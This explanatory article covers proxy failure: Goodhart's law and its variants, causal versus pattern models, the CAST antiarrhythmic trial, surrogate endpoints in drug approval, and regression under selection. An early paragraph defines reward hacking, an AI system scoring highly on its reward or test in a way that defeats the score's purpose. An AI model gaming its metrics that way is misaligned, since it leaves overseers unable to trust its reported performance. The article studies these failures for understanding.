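# Proxy failure: what goes wrong when surface patterns stand in for causal mechanisms

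## What separates a pattern from a mechanism

Proxy failure occurs when people rely on an indirect sign of something they care about, and doing so stops helping that thing or starts to harm it. Institutions and machine-learning systems (computer programs that learn from examples) can fail in the same way. The thing people care about, such as health, learning or a correct computer program, is the *target*. Targets tend to be slow, expensive or impossible to observe, so people use a *proxy*, a quantity they can observe, such as a blood test result, an exam mark or the number of automated checks a program passes.

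Proxies are a subset of *surface signs*, observable features that tend to accompany the target whether or not they help cause it. A crowded dining room and a skilled chef visible through the kitchen door are both surface signs of good cooking, but only the chef makes the food good. Someone who only wants to guess where to eat can ignore that difference, but an owner who wants better food needs to know which sign causes it.

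Some fields have their own terms. In medicine, a *surrogate endpoint* is a laboratory or clinical measure that researchers use in a trial in place of how patients feel, function or survive. In machine learning, a *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses features unrelated to the intended task but works on the training data, the examples a system learned from. *Reward hacking* occurs when an AI system scores highly on its reward or test in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

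### The gearbox

In his essay *Gears vs Behavior*, the researcher John Wentworth imagines a closed box with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Turning the crank turns the wheel. Experimenters hold a public contest to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's. They collect hundreds of thousands of measurements, give contestants 70% of them to build models with, and withhold the other 30% for testing. Hundreds of teams enter, and several of the best merge their algorithms into a model that predicts the wheel's rotation very accurately.

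However, the pattern between crank and wheel doesn't include the gears, so it reveals almost nothing about what is under the lid. A train of three gears can turn the wheel exactly as a train of five does, and nobody could distinguish the two boxes from crank-and-wheel data, however much they collected.

The contest winner is a *pattern model*, which describes which observations go together but not what produces them. A *mechanism model* describes the parts and causal relations that produce an outcome, and people can check it separately from the outcome. Wentworth calls this a "gears-level model", and his test is whether the model could get all of the box's outward behaviour right and still turn out false when somebody looks inside. A diagram with three gears passes this test, but the contest winner fails because it makes no claim about the inside.

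This matters little if the owner only wants to predict a hand-turned wheel. But suppose someone attaches a motor that spins the crank faster than anyone could by hand, and all the measurements came from people turning it. The model's predictions may still be right if its formula happens to extend that far, but its accuracy at low speeds is little reason to trust it at high ones. This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which people learned a model and those in which they use it. Someone who has seen the gears can use them to predict how the wheel will turn at the new speed, provided the gears hold together.

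Wentworth's box also has a switch on top that disconnects the gears, and nobody has ever flipped it. If someone does, the wheel will stop following the crank, while the contest model will still predict rotation. Every measurement was taken with the switch in the same position, so nobody can learn its effect from the data, but anyone who opens the lid can see what it does.

Throwing the switch is an *intervention*, which means setting a variable from outside rather than observing it. A pattern can mislead about interventions even when every part of the machine works. The position of a speedometer's needle predicts the wheel's speed almost perfectly, but pushing the needle up with a finger doesn't make the wheel turn faster. A model that contains only the pattern, that needle and wheel speed rise together, can't distinguish a needle moved by the wheel from one moved by a finger.

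The two sorts of model are not completely separate, because outward behaviour sometimes reveals a little about the inside. If the wheel's rotation depends only on what the crank is doing now, the box probably holds no flywheel, a heavy disc that would keep turning on its own momentum. With prior knowledge, we can infer more. In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small biases in how often each face came up. A table of those frequencies is a pattern model.

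In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes asked instead how making a die could introduce such biases. He guessed that the manufacturer's last cut was the hardest to get even, which would leave one axis of the cube a different length from the other two. The hollow pips would also remove slightly more weight from the faces with more spots. Jaynes checked these guesses against Wolf's numbers and found that one die was slightly short between its 3 and 4 faces, and that the pips had slightly shifted its centre of mass. Those two flaws accounted for all the bias. As Wentworth points out, anyone who found the die could test this conclusion with calipers, without rolling it.

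### Goodhart's remark and the later slogan

In the early 1970s central banks relied on a pattern to try to control inflation, which they could not set directly. They set a target for a monetary aggregate, one of several measures of the money in an economy. Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had until then kept the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. Britain changed its approach to monetary management in 1971. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Charles Goodhart (1984), an economist who had spent many years at the Bank of England, described the experience of running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

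By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. Some weakening was to be expected after the oil shock, the jump in inflation and the property boom and bust of those years. But Goodhart later recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns had seemed most extreme for the aggregates that central banks had chosen to target. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, he turned this observation into a law and named it after himself: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He meant it as a joke. It was based on a limited number of observations and, unlike the Lucas critique (the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes), had no deeper analysis behind it.

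The regularities Goodhart had in mind are real, but they depend on the institutions in place during data collection, as Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* Steele gives the example of wedding ring sales, which rise and fall a little before weddings do and perhaps a year or so before births do. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

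Most people know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." That wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a study of audit in British universities, where she was drawing on an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin. She argued that the more everyone expects students to get an upper-second-class mark, the less that mark distinguishes one student from another. Strathern uses "target" as managers do, to mean a figure that somebody has to reach. Such a figure is usually a proxy for the real goal.

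The two sentences make different claims. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, one that the authorities can influence and one that they care about. Strathern's is about a single measure, and read literally, it implies that every numerical goal is bad, even one that aims at exactly the right thing. The economics writer Dan Davies objects to this reading in *goodhart as epistemologist*. He takes the original to be about policy that works through proxies for a complex system's internal states, which nobody can observe directly.

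A thermostat uses temperature as both a measure and a target, and temperature remains a good measure. Davies makes the same point about counting infections in a campaign to eliminate smallpox. These examples contradict the slogan but not Goodhart's own claim, because neither uses one quantity as a proxy for another. Davies adds that central banks have since largely given up intermediate targets and now target inflation itself.

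A thermostat is reliable only while its sensor reading matches the room's temperature. If there is a lamp under the sensor, the reading becomes a poor proxy for the warmth of the air by the window. Davies acknowledges that aiming at the right quantity doesn't guarantee success, since people can still game the system. He treats gaming as a larger and more complicated problem than the one Goodhart encountered.

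Goodhart's original formulation did not include cheating. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, observe that the word "gaming" does not appear in it and became common in economics and public administration only in the early 2000s. Goodhart's later account allows for cheating. He writes that authorities that have announced a figure often want to show that they have met it, and may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others to claim success.

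Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more likely it will be to distort the social processes it is meant to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think Campbell arguably has the better claim to priority.

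### Four variants, and a case outside them

"Goodhart's law" has so many versions that it now covers several different failures. Scott Garrabrant separated four of them in an online essay, and he and David Manheim later defined them more precisely. All four involve *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly someone selects or changes options to raise the proxy. A basketball scout who judges players by their height can illustrate each one.

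The *regressional* variant requires only an imperfect proxy. Height helps in basketball, but so do speed, skill and other things. The tallest player at a trial is likely to be good, but less good than his height alone would suggest, and he is probably not the best player there. Selecting on a proxy also selects for whatever makes it differ from the target, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this happens with any inexact measure. This may also have affected the central banks. Each picked the aggregate whose past looked steadiest, and the best-looking record among several is usually due in small part to luck. Losing that luck seems too small an effect to explain a collapse, but it would have made some disappointment likely anyway.

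In the *extremal* variant, the scout selects for heights beyond the ordinary range, where height no longer goes with ability on the court. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. A pituitary disorder caused his height, so what scouts know about players of two metres does not apply to him. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this case, in which a different process takes over at the extreme, from one in which the relationship stays the same but the scout's rule is a rough approximation that can work well for ordinary players and badly for giants.

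Both of these failures can happen when a scout chooses among players as they are, but the *causal* variant requires an intervention. A coach who notices that tall teams win and gives his players platform shoes makes them taller without improving their chances of winning, and may reduce those chances if the shoes cause injuries. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases in which the person intervening has made no mistake about the original relationship. For example, a company may have accurate wind records for a region, then build so many windmills there that they slow the wind and the records no longer predict it.

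The *adversarial* variant involves another party with different goals. Players who know that scouts like height have a reason to overstate theirs by a few centimetres, and those most willing to exaggerate gain the most. Sometimes the person in charge creates the opposing interest by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly only a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras for the money. The four variants often occur together. A player who lies about his height also makes reported height a noisier proxy, which worsens the regressional problem for every scout who relies on it.

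A proxy can also fail when nobody is manipulating or optimising it. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the relationship between proxy and goal to collapse, so their scheme excludes collapses with other causes. For example, someone who judges the hour by traffic noise will oversleep or wake in a panic on a public holiday. The noise stops indicating the time because the holiday has changed the traffic, even though no driver was trying to fool the sleeper and the sleeper had done nothing to affect the traffic.

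This is a distribution shift on its own. It can look much like the extremal variant, since in both a relationship learned in one range fails in another, but in the extremal variant the search for a high score causes the change in conditions. Real episodes can mix the two. The oil shock would have disturbed the monetary relationships of the 1970s even if no central bank had tried to exploit them, and Goodhart suspected something more only because the damage was concentrated in the chosen aggregates.

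Goodhart's law concerns measures under pressure, so it doesn't directly apply to forming beliefs from surface signs. A visitor who takes a crowded dining room as evidence of good cooking puts no pressure on anything and may be right for years. The law becomes relevant when people act on such beliefs. If enough visitors choose restaurants by the crowd, owners have a reason to seat the first arrivals by the window to make the room look busy. An owner who thinks crowds cause good cooking may fill the tables with friends, expecting the food to improve. Even a single visitor can make the sign fail by searching a whole city for the most crowded restaurant, which may be crowded because it is beside the railway station.

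## Why a good predictor can be useless or harmful to act on

A restaurant owner who fills his tables with friends mistakes a sign of good food for a cause of it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright built an argument about causation on a similar case in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979). TIAA, a company that insures American college teachers, told her in a letter that its policyholders live longer on average than people who insure with ordinary commercial companies, but admitted that it "simply wouldn't be true" to say she would live longer if she bought a policy.

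Both statements can be true, because college teachers tend to have healthy habits and good basic health, which lengthen their lives regardless of who insures them. An insurer can set prices using the pattern as it stands, but someone who hopes to live longer can't use it to do so.

### Cartwright's argument

Bertrand Russell had argued that the only laws of nature are laws of association, which describe how often things occur together, and that nobody can derive causal principles from them. Cartwright accepted the second claim and rejected the first. Thirty years later Cartwright (2009), in *How To Do Things With Causes*, restated her argument as three premises and a conclusion, which run roughly as follows:

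1. Some associations are better than others for predicting whether a strategy will work.
2. A strategy A is effective for a result R if A makes R more likely among people in the same background situation K. In symbols, P(R | A, K) > P(R | not A, K).
3. K has to fix all the other causes of R, and nothing else.
4. So the difference between effective and ineffective strategies depends on facts about causes as well as on associations.

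Cartwright defends the first premise with examples she expects nobody to dispute. Quitting smoking lengthens life, but buying a TIAA policy doesn't. French canal builders in Central America found that spraying oil on the swamps helped control malaria, while burying contaminated blankets had no effect. These facts didn't depend on what the builders believed or wanted.

The second premise requires comparing like with like because a raw correlation can hide a causal effect or even point in the opposite direction. Suppose smoking causes heart disease, but exercise prevents it more strongly. If most smokers exercise, smokers as a group may have less heart disease than non-smokers. Yet smokers still have more heart disease than non-smokers with the same exercise habits. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

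The third premise carries most of the weight, and a small calculation helps to show why. Let H be a hidden cause that half of all people have, such as a healthy way of life. Let X be a surface sign, holding a policy, and let Y be the outcome, living to 90. People with H hold a policy with probability 0.9 and reach 90 with probability 0.8. For people without H, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. The policy itself has no effect on anyone's health. In a population of 1,000 we would expect these numbers:

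| Group | People | Reach 90 |
|---|---|---|
| H, with policy | 450 | 360 |
| H, no policy | 50 | 40 |
| No H, with policy | 50 | 10 |
| No H, no policy | 450 | 90 |

Of the 500 policyholders, 370 reach 90, so P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that we observe X, is 0.74. Among the other 500 people, the probability of reaching 90 is 0.26, so holding a policy is useful for forecasting who will reach that age.

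Now a government makes everybody buy a policy. Half the population still has H, so the probability of reaching 90 is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as before. Statisticians often write this quantity as P(Y | do(X)), where "do" marks an intervention. Holding a policy predicted long life only because policyholders were more likely to have H. Once everyone has a policy, holding one no longer helps identify who has H, so the government has lost a useful predictor without extending anyone's life.

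Someone who wants to do without causes can answer that the table already contains the right advice. Among people with H, 80% reach 90 whether or not they hold a policy, and among people without H, 20% do. Comparing people with the same background therefore shows, from frequencies alone, that policies do nothing. Cartwright's own 1979 formula for judging a strategy likewise averages the success rates within each background, weighted by how common each background is, which gives 0.5 here. On this view, the only mistake in the insurance case is to stop conditioning too early, and correlations would suffice given enough background facts.

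But the calculation is correct only because we already know what H is. Suppose instead that X is a drug and H is a state of health it brings about, with every number in the table unchanged. Half the population takes the drug. Nine in ten of them reach the healthy state, against one in ten of the rest, and that state raises the chance of living to 90 from 0.2 to 0.8. Giving the drug to everyone would raise the share who reach 90 from 0.5 to 0.74. Yet someone who compared people with the same H would again find no difference between those who took the drug and those who didn't, and would reject an effective drug.

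Cartwright's formula avoids this error by not holding fixed anything on the path from a cause to its effect, but applying it requires knowing what is on that path. Knowing that H came before X would also settle this case, but the table doesn't show their order. Cartwright accepts that two worlds could have all the same laws of association but different causal laws. She also allows that some sets of probabilities fit only one set of causal laws, so the objector would be right in some cases.

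Cartwright's other example concerns admissions to the graduate school at Berkeley, which had rejected a larger share of its female applicants than of its male ones. When Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell divided the figures among the 85 departments, they found that most departments admitted women at about the same rate as men, or a higher one. Women tended to apply to the departments that rejected most people. Many readers took this as clearing Berkeley of discrimination. Cartwright asks what they would have thought if the difference had disappeared when the researchers divided applicants by how well they could roller-skate. Nobody would accept that as a defence, because we already know, independently of the figures, that applying to a crowded department can cause rejection and that skating ability doesn't.

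Cartwright argues that many misleading correlations are stable over time, hold in one random sample after another and pass any statistical test we set. Collecting more data would only confirm the link between TIAA policies and long life, for example. The objector may be right that a pattern involving roller skates would be a fluke of limited data and that the true probabilities would not change, but this objection doesn't apply to stable correlations.

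### Weather forecasts and engineering

Economists noticed the same distinction decades earlier. In November 1941, Jakob Marschak asked the Rockefeller Foundation for money to hire Trygve Haavelmo for a study of consumer demand. In his note, quoted in Bjerkholt (2010), *The “Meteorological” and the “Engineering” Type of Econometric Inference*, Marschak called Haavelmo one of very few people who understood that econometrics has two kinds of problem. "Meteorological" problems involve predicting events that nobody controls, while "engineering" problems involve estimating what a given government policy would do. He warned that the regression coefficients, which measure how much one quantity changes with another, are often quite different for the two.

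To take an example that isn't Marschak's, if umbrellas cost more in wet months because more people want them, a shopkeeper who sees a high price can correctly forecast high sales. But a finance minister who raises the price with a tax will lower sales. Even if both work from the same records, the shopkeeper needs a positive coefficient on price and the minister needs a negative one. Marschak and Haavelmo thought that with the right methods, economists could sometimes recover the relationships a policymaker needs by passively observing the economy, without waiting for experiments.

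Acting on a genuine cause can still fail to produce the expected effect. In 2009 Cartwright still believed her conclusion about causes and strategies, but called her own argument for it "badly flawed". The flaw was in the second premise. Comparing people in the same background situation is a good way to find out whether A causes R, but introducing A usually changes the background too.

Her example is California's programme to reduce class sizes. Smaller classes help children learn, but halving every class requires twice as many teachers and classrooms. The state cut class sizes everywhere within a short time, without enough qualified teachers or space. Poor teaching and facilities cancelled the benefit, and reading scores did not rise as intended.

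Cartwright adds that most causal laws hold only inside some particular arrangement of parts. Pressing one lever in a car reliably makes the car accelerate, but almost no other lever accelerates the thing it is attached to. So someone who acts on a proxy needs to know both that it causes the target and that their way of changing it leaves the rest of the arrangement unchanged.

### The CAST trial

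In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats (arrhythmias) in heart patients, expecting the drugs to save lives. They were relying on a causal explanation as well as a correlation. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. Afterwards the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, may contract before it has time to fill. These extra beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, completely chaotic electrical activity that soon kills unless someone shocks the heart. Epidemiological studies had linked between 25% and 50% of sudden cardiac deaths to arrhythmias, and several drugs suppressed the extra beats. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*, quotes this reasoning from the philosopher Jeremy Howick.

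The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation. It began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres in the United States and elsewhere. According to the 2026 review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable monitor. The investigators first gave patients the drugs openly to find out who responded, according to Veeva's register entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. They then randomly assigned only the responders to a drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which. The trial therefore counted deaths among people in whom the drugs had already improved the surrogate.

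In April 1989 the investigators stopped using two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to those drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). The death rates were 8.3% and 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Some accounts give the interim count of 56 and 22 deaths. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, and other heart problems killed 17 and 5. The investigators could not say how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

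The doctors believed that heart damage caused extra beats, which led to fibrillation and death. CAST didn't refute all of this account, but the account left out the drugs' other effects on a damaged heart. The death counts fit two explanations. Suppressing the beats may have done some good while the drugs did more harm by another route, or the beats may have been mainly a sign of the damage, so that suppressing them did no good.

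Howick concludes from CAST that doctors should trust randomised trials over reasoning about mechanisms. Leefmann counters with a fuller history by another philosopher, Bennett Holman, in which experts never agreed on the mechanism. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the idea that extra beats bring on sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and drug companies then organised a conference to decide what evidence the drugs would need for approval. According to Holman, its chairman, Joel Morganroth, had company support and repeatedly headed off critical discussion. The FDA accepted suppression of extra beats as an endpoint, although several of its staff acknowledged that suppressing them didn't guarantee any benefit to patients.

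If Holman is right, the medical profession treated a disputed mechanism as settled, partly because companies had money at stake. That weakens Howick's general case against mechanisms, since considering the experts' views fairly might have led to more cautious prescribing. But finding out how many patients the drugs would kill would still have required counting deaths.

### The Prentice criterion and the surrogate paradox

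In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for surrogates, which *Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes as the first in the field. The test requires that, once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment the patient received does not improve our prediction of the outcome. In symbols, P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S), where T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. The idea is that the treatment's whole effect should pass through the surrogate.

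A drug can improve a marker that predicts death and still increase deaths if it also affects survival in another way. In an invented trial, 1,000 patients get a drug and 1,000 get a placebo. In the placebo group, 200 patients have a normal reading on a blood marker and 4% of them die, while 800 have an abnormal reading and 10% of them die, for a total of 88 deaths. In the drug group, the drug gives 800 patients a normal reading. If it did nothing else, we would expect 32 deaths among those 800 and 20 among the other 200, or 52 in total. But the drug also harms the heart directly, which adds six percentage points to every patient's risk of death. As a result, 80 patients with normal readings and 32 with abnormal readings die, a total of 112 compared with 88 on placebo.

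A company that measured only the marker could truthfully announce that its drug had quadrupled the number of patients with normal readings, and that patients with normal readings die less often, which is true in both groups. The drug would still cause 24 extra deaths per thousand patients compared with the placebo.

This drug fails Prentice's test because, among patients with normal readings, 10% of those who took it die, compared with 4% of those who didn't. But researchers can only run the test with a trial that records deaths, and such a trial already shows that the drug is harmful. Researchers hope to validate a surrogate once and then rely on it for later drugs, but the criterion doesn't guarantee that the next drug will lack a harmful path of its own.

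The criterion has another weakness, even in the trial where researchers check it. Patients in the two groups may have the same surrogate reading for different reasons. A patient on placebo may have a normal reading because of a strong constitution, while a patient on the drug has one because of the drug, so comparing them means comparing different sorts of people. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* states that conditioning on a surrogate is not equivalent to controlling it by experiment. A surrogate can therefore meet the criterion even when the treatment's effect on it isn't what changes the outcome.

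In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the worst case the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed this could happen with surrogates that met several of the formal definitions then in use.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele suggested in 2013 for anyone considering a surrogate. Might the treatment harm patients through a path that bypasses the surrogate? Might a common cause explain why the surrogate and the outcome are correlated? Might the people whose surrogate changes with treatment be different from the people whose outcome depends on the surrogate?

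A drug can improve a marker in more patients than it worsens and still increase deaths, even if it affects survival only through that marker. Suppose 100 patients take such a drug. It corrects the marker in 40 patients who would have survived anyway and worsens it in 10 others, who are the only ones whose survival depends on it. The number of patients with a good marker rises by 30, but ten people die who would have lived without the drug.

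Statisticians have since worked out conditions that rule the paradox out. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three that are enough when they hold together:

- Within each treatment group, higher values of the surrogate go with better outcomes.
- The treatment raises the chance of exceeding any given surrogate value, or at least never lowers it. A rise in the average isn't enough.
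- Among patients with equal surrogate values, those who received the treatment do at least as well as those who didn't.

Both invented drugs fail the last condition. Readers can confirm this because the invented numbers include deaths, but they couldn't check it in a trial that recorded only the surrogate.

### Why HIV viral load has done better

Viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood, is among the most successful surrogates in medicine. AIDS and the deaths it causes take many years to develop, so a trial that waits for them has to be large, slow and expensive. Researchers can instead measure viral load repeatedly in every participant. The 2026 review *Clinical trial simulation of antiviral drugs* lists viral load suppression among the established surrogate endpoints for antiviral drugs.

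Some of the case for viral load came from following untreated patients. *Clinical Prognostic Value of RNA Viral Load and CD4 Cell Counts* reviews studies of how well viral load and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, predict AIDS and death in untreated infection. This is meteorology in Marschak's sense. It helps doctors identify the patients in most danger, but extra heartbeats after a heart attack had also seemed to identify patients at high risk.

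Unlike the heartbeats, viral load was supported by evidence about treatment. In the late 1990s, researchers pooled trials of HIV drugs that had recorded both viral load and illness, and found that larger falls in viral load on treatment were associated with less progression to AIDS and death. The mechanism also gave good reason to expect the same of new drugs. The virus causes the disease and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, so most of their benefit should come from reducing the amount of virus in the body. Viral load doesn't measure a drug's toxicity, so trials have to monitor that separately.

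A proxy can mislead even when a plausible mechanism links it to the outcome, as CD4 counts did in HIV. The virus does its damage largely by destroying CD4 cells, so a drug that restores them should help. Regulators accepted rising CD4 counts as evidence for the first wave of AIDS drugs, according to a 2025 review, *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*. The Concorde trial then compared early and delayed use of zidovudine in people with HIV but no symptoms. Early treatment raised CD4 counts but did not significantly improve survival. *Surrogate end points and their role in clinical trial* (2009), a letter to a pharmacology journal, cites both Concorde and the case of extra heartbeats as warnings about surrogates.

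### How far drug approvals rest on surrogates

The FDA distinguishes two grades of surrogate, according to *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* (2026). A surrogate "known to predict" clinical benefit can support full approval. One that is only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs against serious conditions. Companies that use this route must run further trials to confirm the benefit. The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021, according to the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review in *Strengthening the FDAs Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), so the route accounts for a small share of approvals.

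The 2025 review of reimbursement cites findings that more than half of all drug approvals in the United States and the European Union rest on surrogates. The FDA's public list of acceptable surrogates has more than 100 entries. Joshua Wallach and colleagues looked for meta-analyses, studies that combine the results of several trials, on the surrogates listed for chronic diseases other than cancer. As the medical news site MDedge reported, they found none for 59% of the markers. For most of the others, they found little strong evidence of a link with clinical outcomes. Some of these markers may be good surrogates, but nobody has published the combined trial evidence that would show it.

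Cancer drug approvals have relied more on surrogates in recent years. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 approvals for adult cancers between 2006 and 2025. The share of approvals based on trials whose main endpoint was overall survival fell from 40% in the first five years to 18.7% in 2021–2025. Over the same period, the share based on response rate, which measures how many patients' tumours shrink, rose from 10% to 42.6%. The researchers note that response rate correlates less closely with overall survival than does the measure it has overtaken, the time patients live without their cancer getting worse.

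Their main concern was that most of these approvals were regular. Regular approval does not require the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval does, so doctors may never learn whether a drug that improves the surrogate also helps patients.

Accelerated approval doesn't always produce that evidence either. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, from the American Association for Cancer Research, covers 46 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, which allowed five years for confirmatory trials. Only 43% had shown a clinical benefit, but the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. Outside cancer, Craven (2025), in *Study: Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints*, describes 19 products that moved from accelerated to regular approval. For ten of them the supporting evidence was again a surrogate, and seven had used the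 same endpoint both times. Repeating a trial with the same marker makes it more certain that the drug changes the marker, but doesn't show whether changing the marker helps patients.

Approving a drug because it improves a proxy sometimes works. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) give the example of the diabetes drug Jardiance, which the FDA approved because it lowered blood glucose. Two years later, a trial showed that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. Patients got the drug sooner than if the FDA had waited for that result. They contrast this with aducanumab, which the FDA approved for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared plaque from the brain. They report that later results showed no effect on how patients fared, and that the manufacturer withdrew it.

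### Judging a surrogate as a causal question

Hsiao and colleagues consider the situation regulators usually face. An old trial, A, recorded both the surrogate and the outcome. A new trial, B, has recorded only the surrogate, which the drug improved. Researchers can check the conditions that rule out the paradox in trial A, but the result applies to trial B only if the surrogate relates to the outcome in exactly the same way there, which Hsiao and colleagues think is unlikely.

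They therefore ask how different trial B would have to be for the drug to do harm. They take the curves that link surrogate to outcome in trial A and generate many altered versions within a chosen distance of the originals. They then apply each version to the surrogate values from trial B to calculate the drug's average effect on the outcome. The surrogate is unreliable if slightly altered curves often give a harmful effect, and safer to rely on if only very different curves do. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) develops the approach for cases where several past trials are available.

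The calculation quantifies the danger from a distribution shift, but someone still has to decide how large a shift to allow for. That depends on what the new drug does in the body and who is taking it. Hsiao and colleagues don't claim to know these things, and say that clinicians should address the question before or alongside the statistics.

Doctors face the same problem when they generalise from a failure. According to the review of flecainide, they went too far in applying the results of CAST to other kinds of heart disease, because the trial had enrolled only a particular high-risk group of heart attack survivors.

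*Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) explains why the obvious way to find better surrogates with machine learning can fail. That method fits a model that predicts the outcome from everything doctors measured after treatment, and uses the prediction as the surrogate. If a background condition affects both the measurements and the outcome, the model learns that connection along with any causal one. It may give the most weight to a measurement that predicts death very well but that the treatment doesn't affect.

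Margueritte and colleagues also point out a limit that more data can't remove. Ideally we would know whether a drug improves the outcome in the same patients whose surrogate it improves. But no patient both takes the drug and goes without it, so nobody can observe either effect in a single person. Even infinitely many randomised trials would not show how the two effects are related across individuals. Average effects are easier to learn and are enough for many decisions. The team's own methods aim for something between individual and overall average effects, namely average effects among patients with similar characteristics. These methods depend on causal assumptions that the researchers have to defend for each problem.

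Xu and colleagues show that a surrogate can be highly correlated with an outcome even when treatment moves the two in opposite directions. In their simplest example, A is 1 for people who receive a treatment and 0 for everyone else, and X is a background trait that half the population has. The surrogate is S = A + αX + noise, and the outcome is Y = −A + αX + noise, so treatment always raises the surrogate by one unit and lowers the outcome by one unit. Yet if α, the strength of the trait's effect, is 10, the correlation between S and Y is about 0.94, and it approaches 1 as α grows. This happens because the trait dominates both quantities, much as healthy habits dominated the insurance figures.

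A surrogate can mislead even when a treatment improves both the surrogate and the outcome for everyone. In another example, people differ in a trait X spread evenly between 0 and 1. Treatment improves the surrogate by α + βX and the outcome by α − βX. With α = 2 and β = 1, everyone benefits, so if there is enough treatment for all, following the surrogate leads to the right decision. If there is only enough for half, someone following the surrogate will treat the people with the highest X, whose outcomes improve by 1.25 on average. The average would be 1.5 if people were chosen at random and 1.75 if they were chosen by the true outcome. Choosing by the surrogate is therefore worse than choosing at random, even though the surrogate passes the test of never confusing benefit with harm.

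These problems aren't specific to medicine. Xu and colleagues mention advertisers, who care about sales but often pay for clicks. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi treat a hidden common cause as one of three causal structures that can make a machine-learning system's proxy diverge from its true goal. A 2026 talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, made the point more generally in its title, *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*. Researchers often judge a metric for an AI system by whether it correlates with what they care about. According to the talk's abstract, that correlation doesn't establish whether improving the metric will keep improving the target as the system is optimised harder.

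The abstract's model is the Watt governor, a feedback device that adjusts a steam engine's supply of steam to match demand. People who optimise a surrogate also rely on feedback, since they keep a change if the surrogate improves and expect the target to have improved too. This is useful as long as the two improve together. Even if a surrogate and a target have been closely correlated across every option tried so far, the next change may improve the surrogate without improving the target.

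## What happens when a proxy is pushed hard

An employer gives a test to 1,000 applicants for one job and hires whoever scores highest, using the score as a proxy for job performance. Nobody cheats, and taking the test doesn't change how well anyone would do the work. This involves no intervention, so if the person hired does worse than expected from the score, selection alone is the cause.

Suppose each applicant's score is their true ability, which is the target, plus an error due to luck on the day. Ability and luck are independent, and each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because the two vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score, so an applicant who scores m has an expected ability of m/2.

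The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the average largest value in n draws from a standard normal distribution as about (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is 3.24 when n is 1,000. So the best of the 1,000 scores is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6, and the person who got it has an expected ability of about 2.3.

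An employer who takes the score at face value will find the new hire half as good as expected. But a random applicant has an expected ability of 0, so the test still helps a lot, and choosing from more applicants helps further. With a million applicants, the top score would be about 6.9 and the ability behind it about 3.4. This example involves only the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. The target rises more slowly than the proxy, but it still rises, so the employer is disappointed but not yet harmed.

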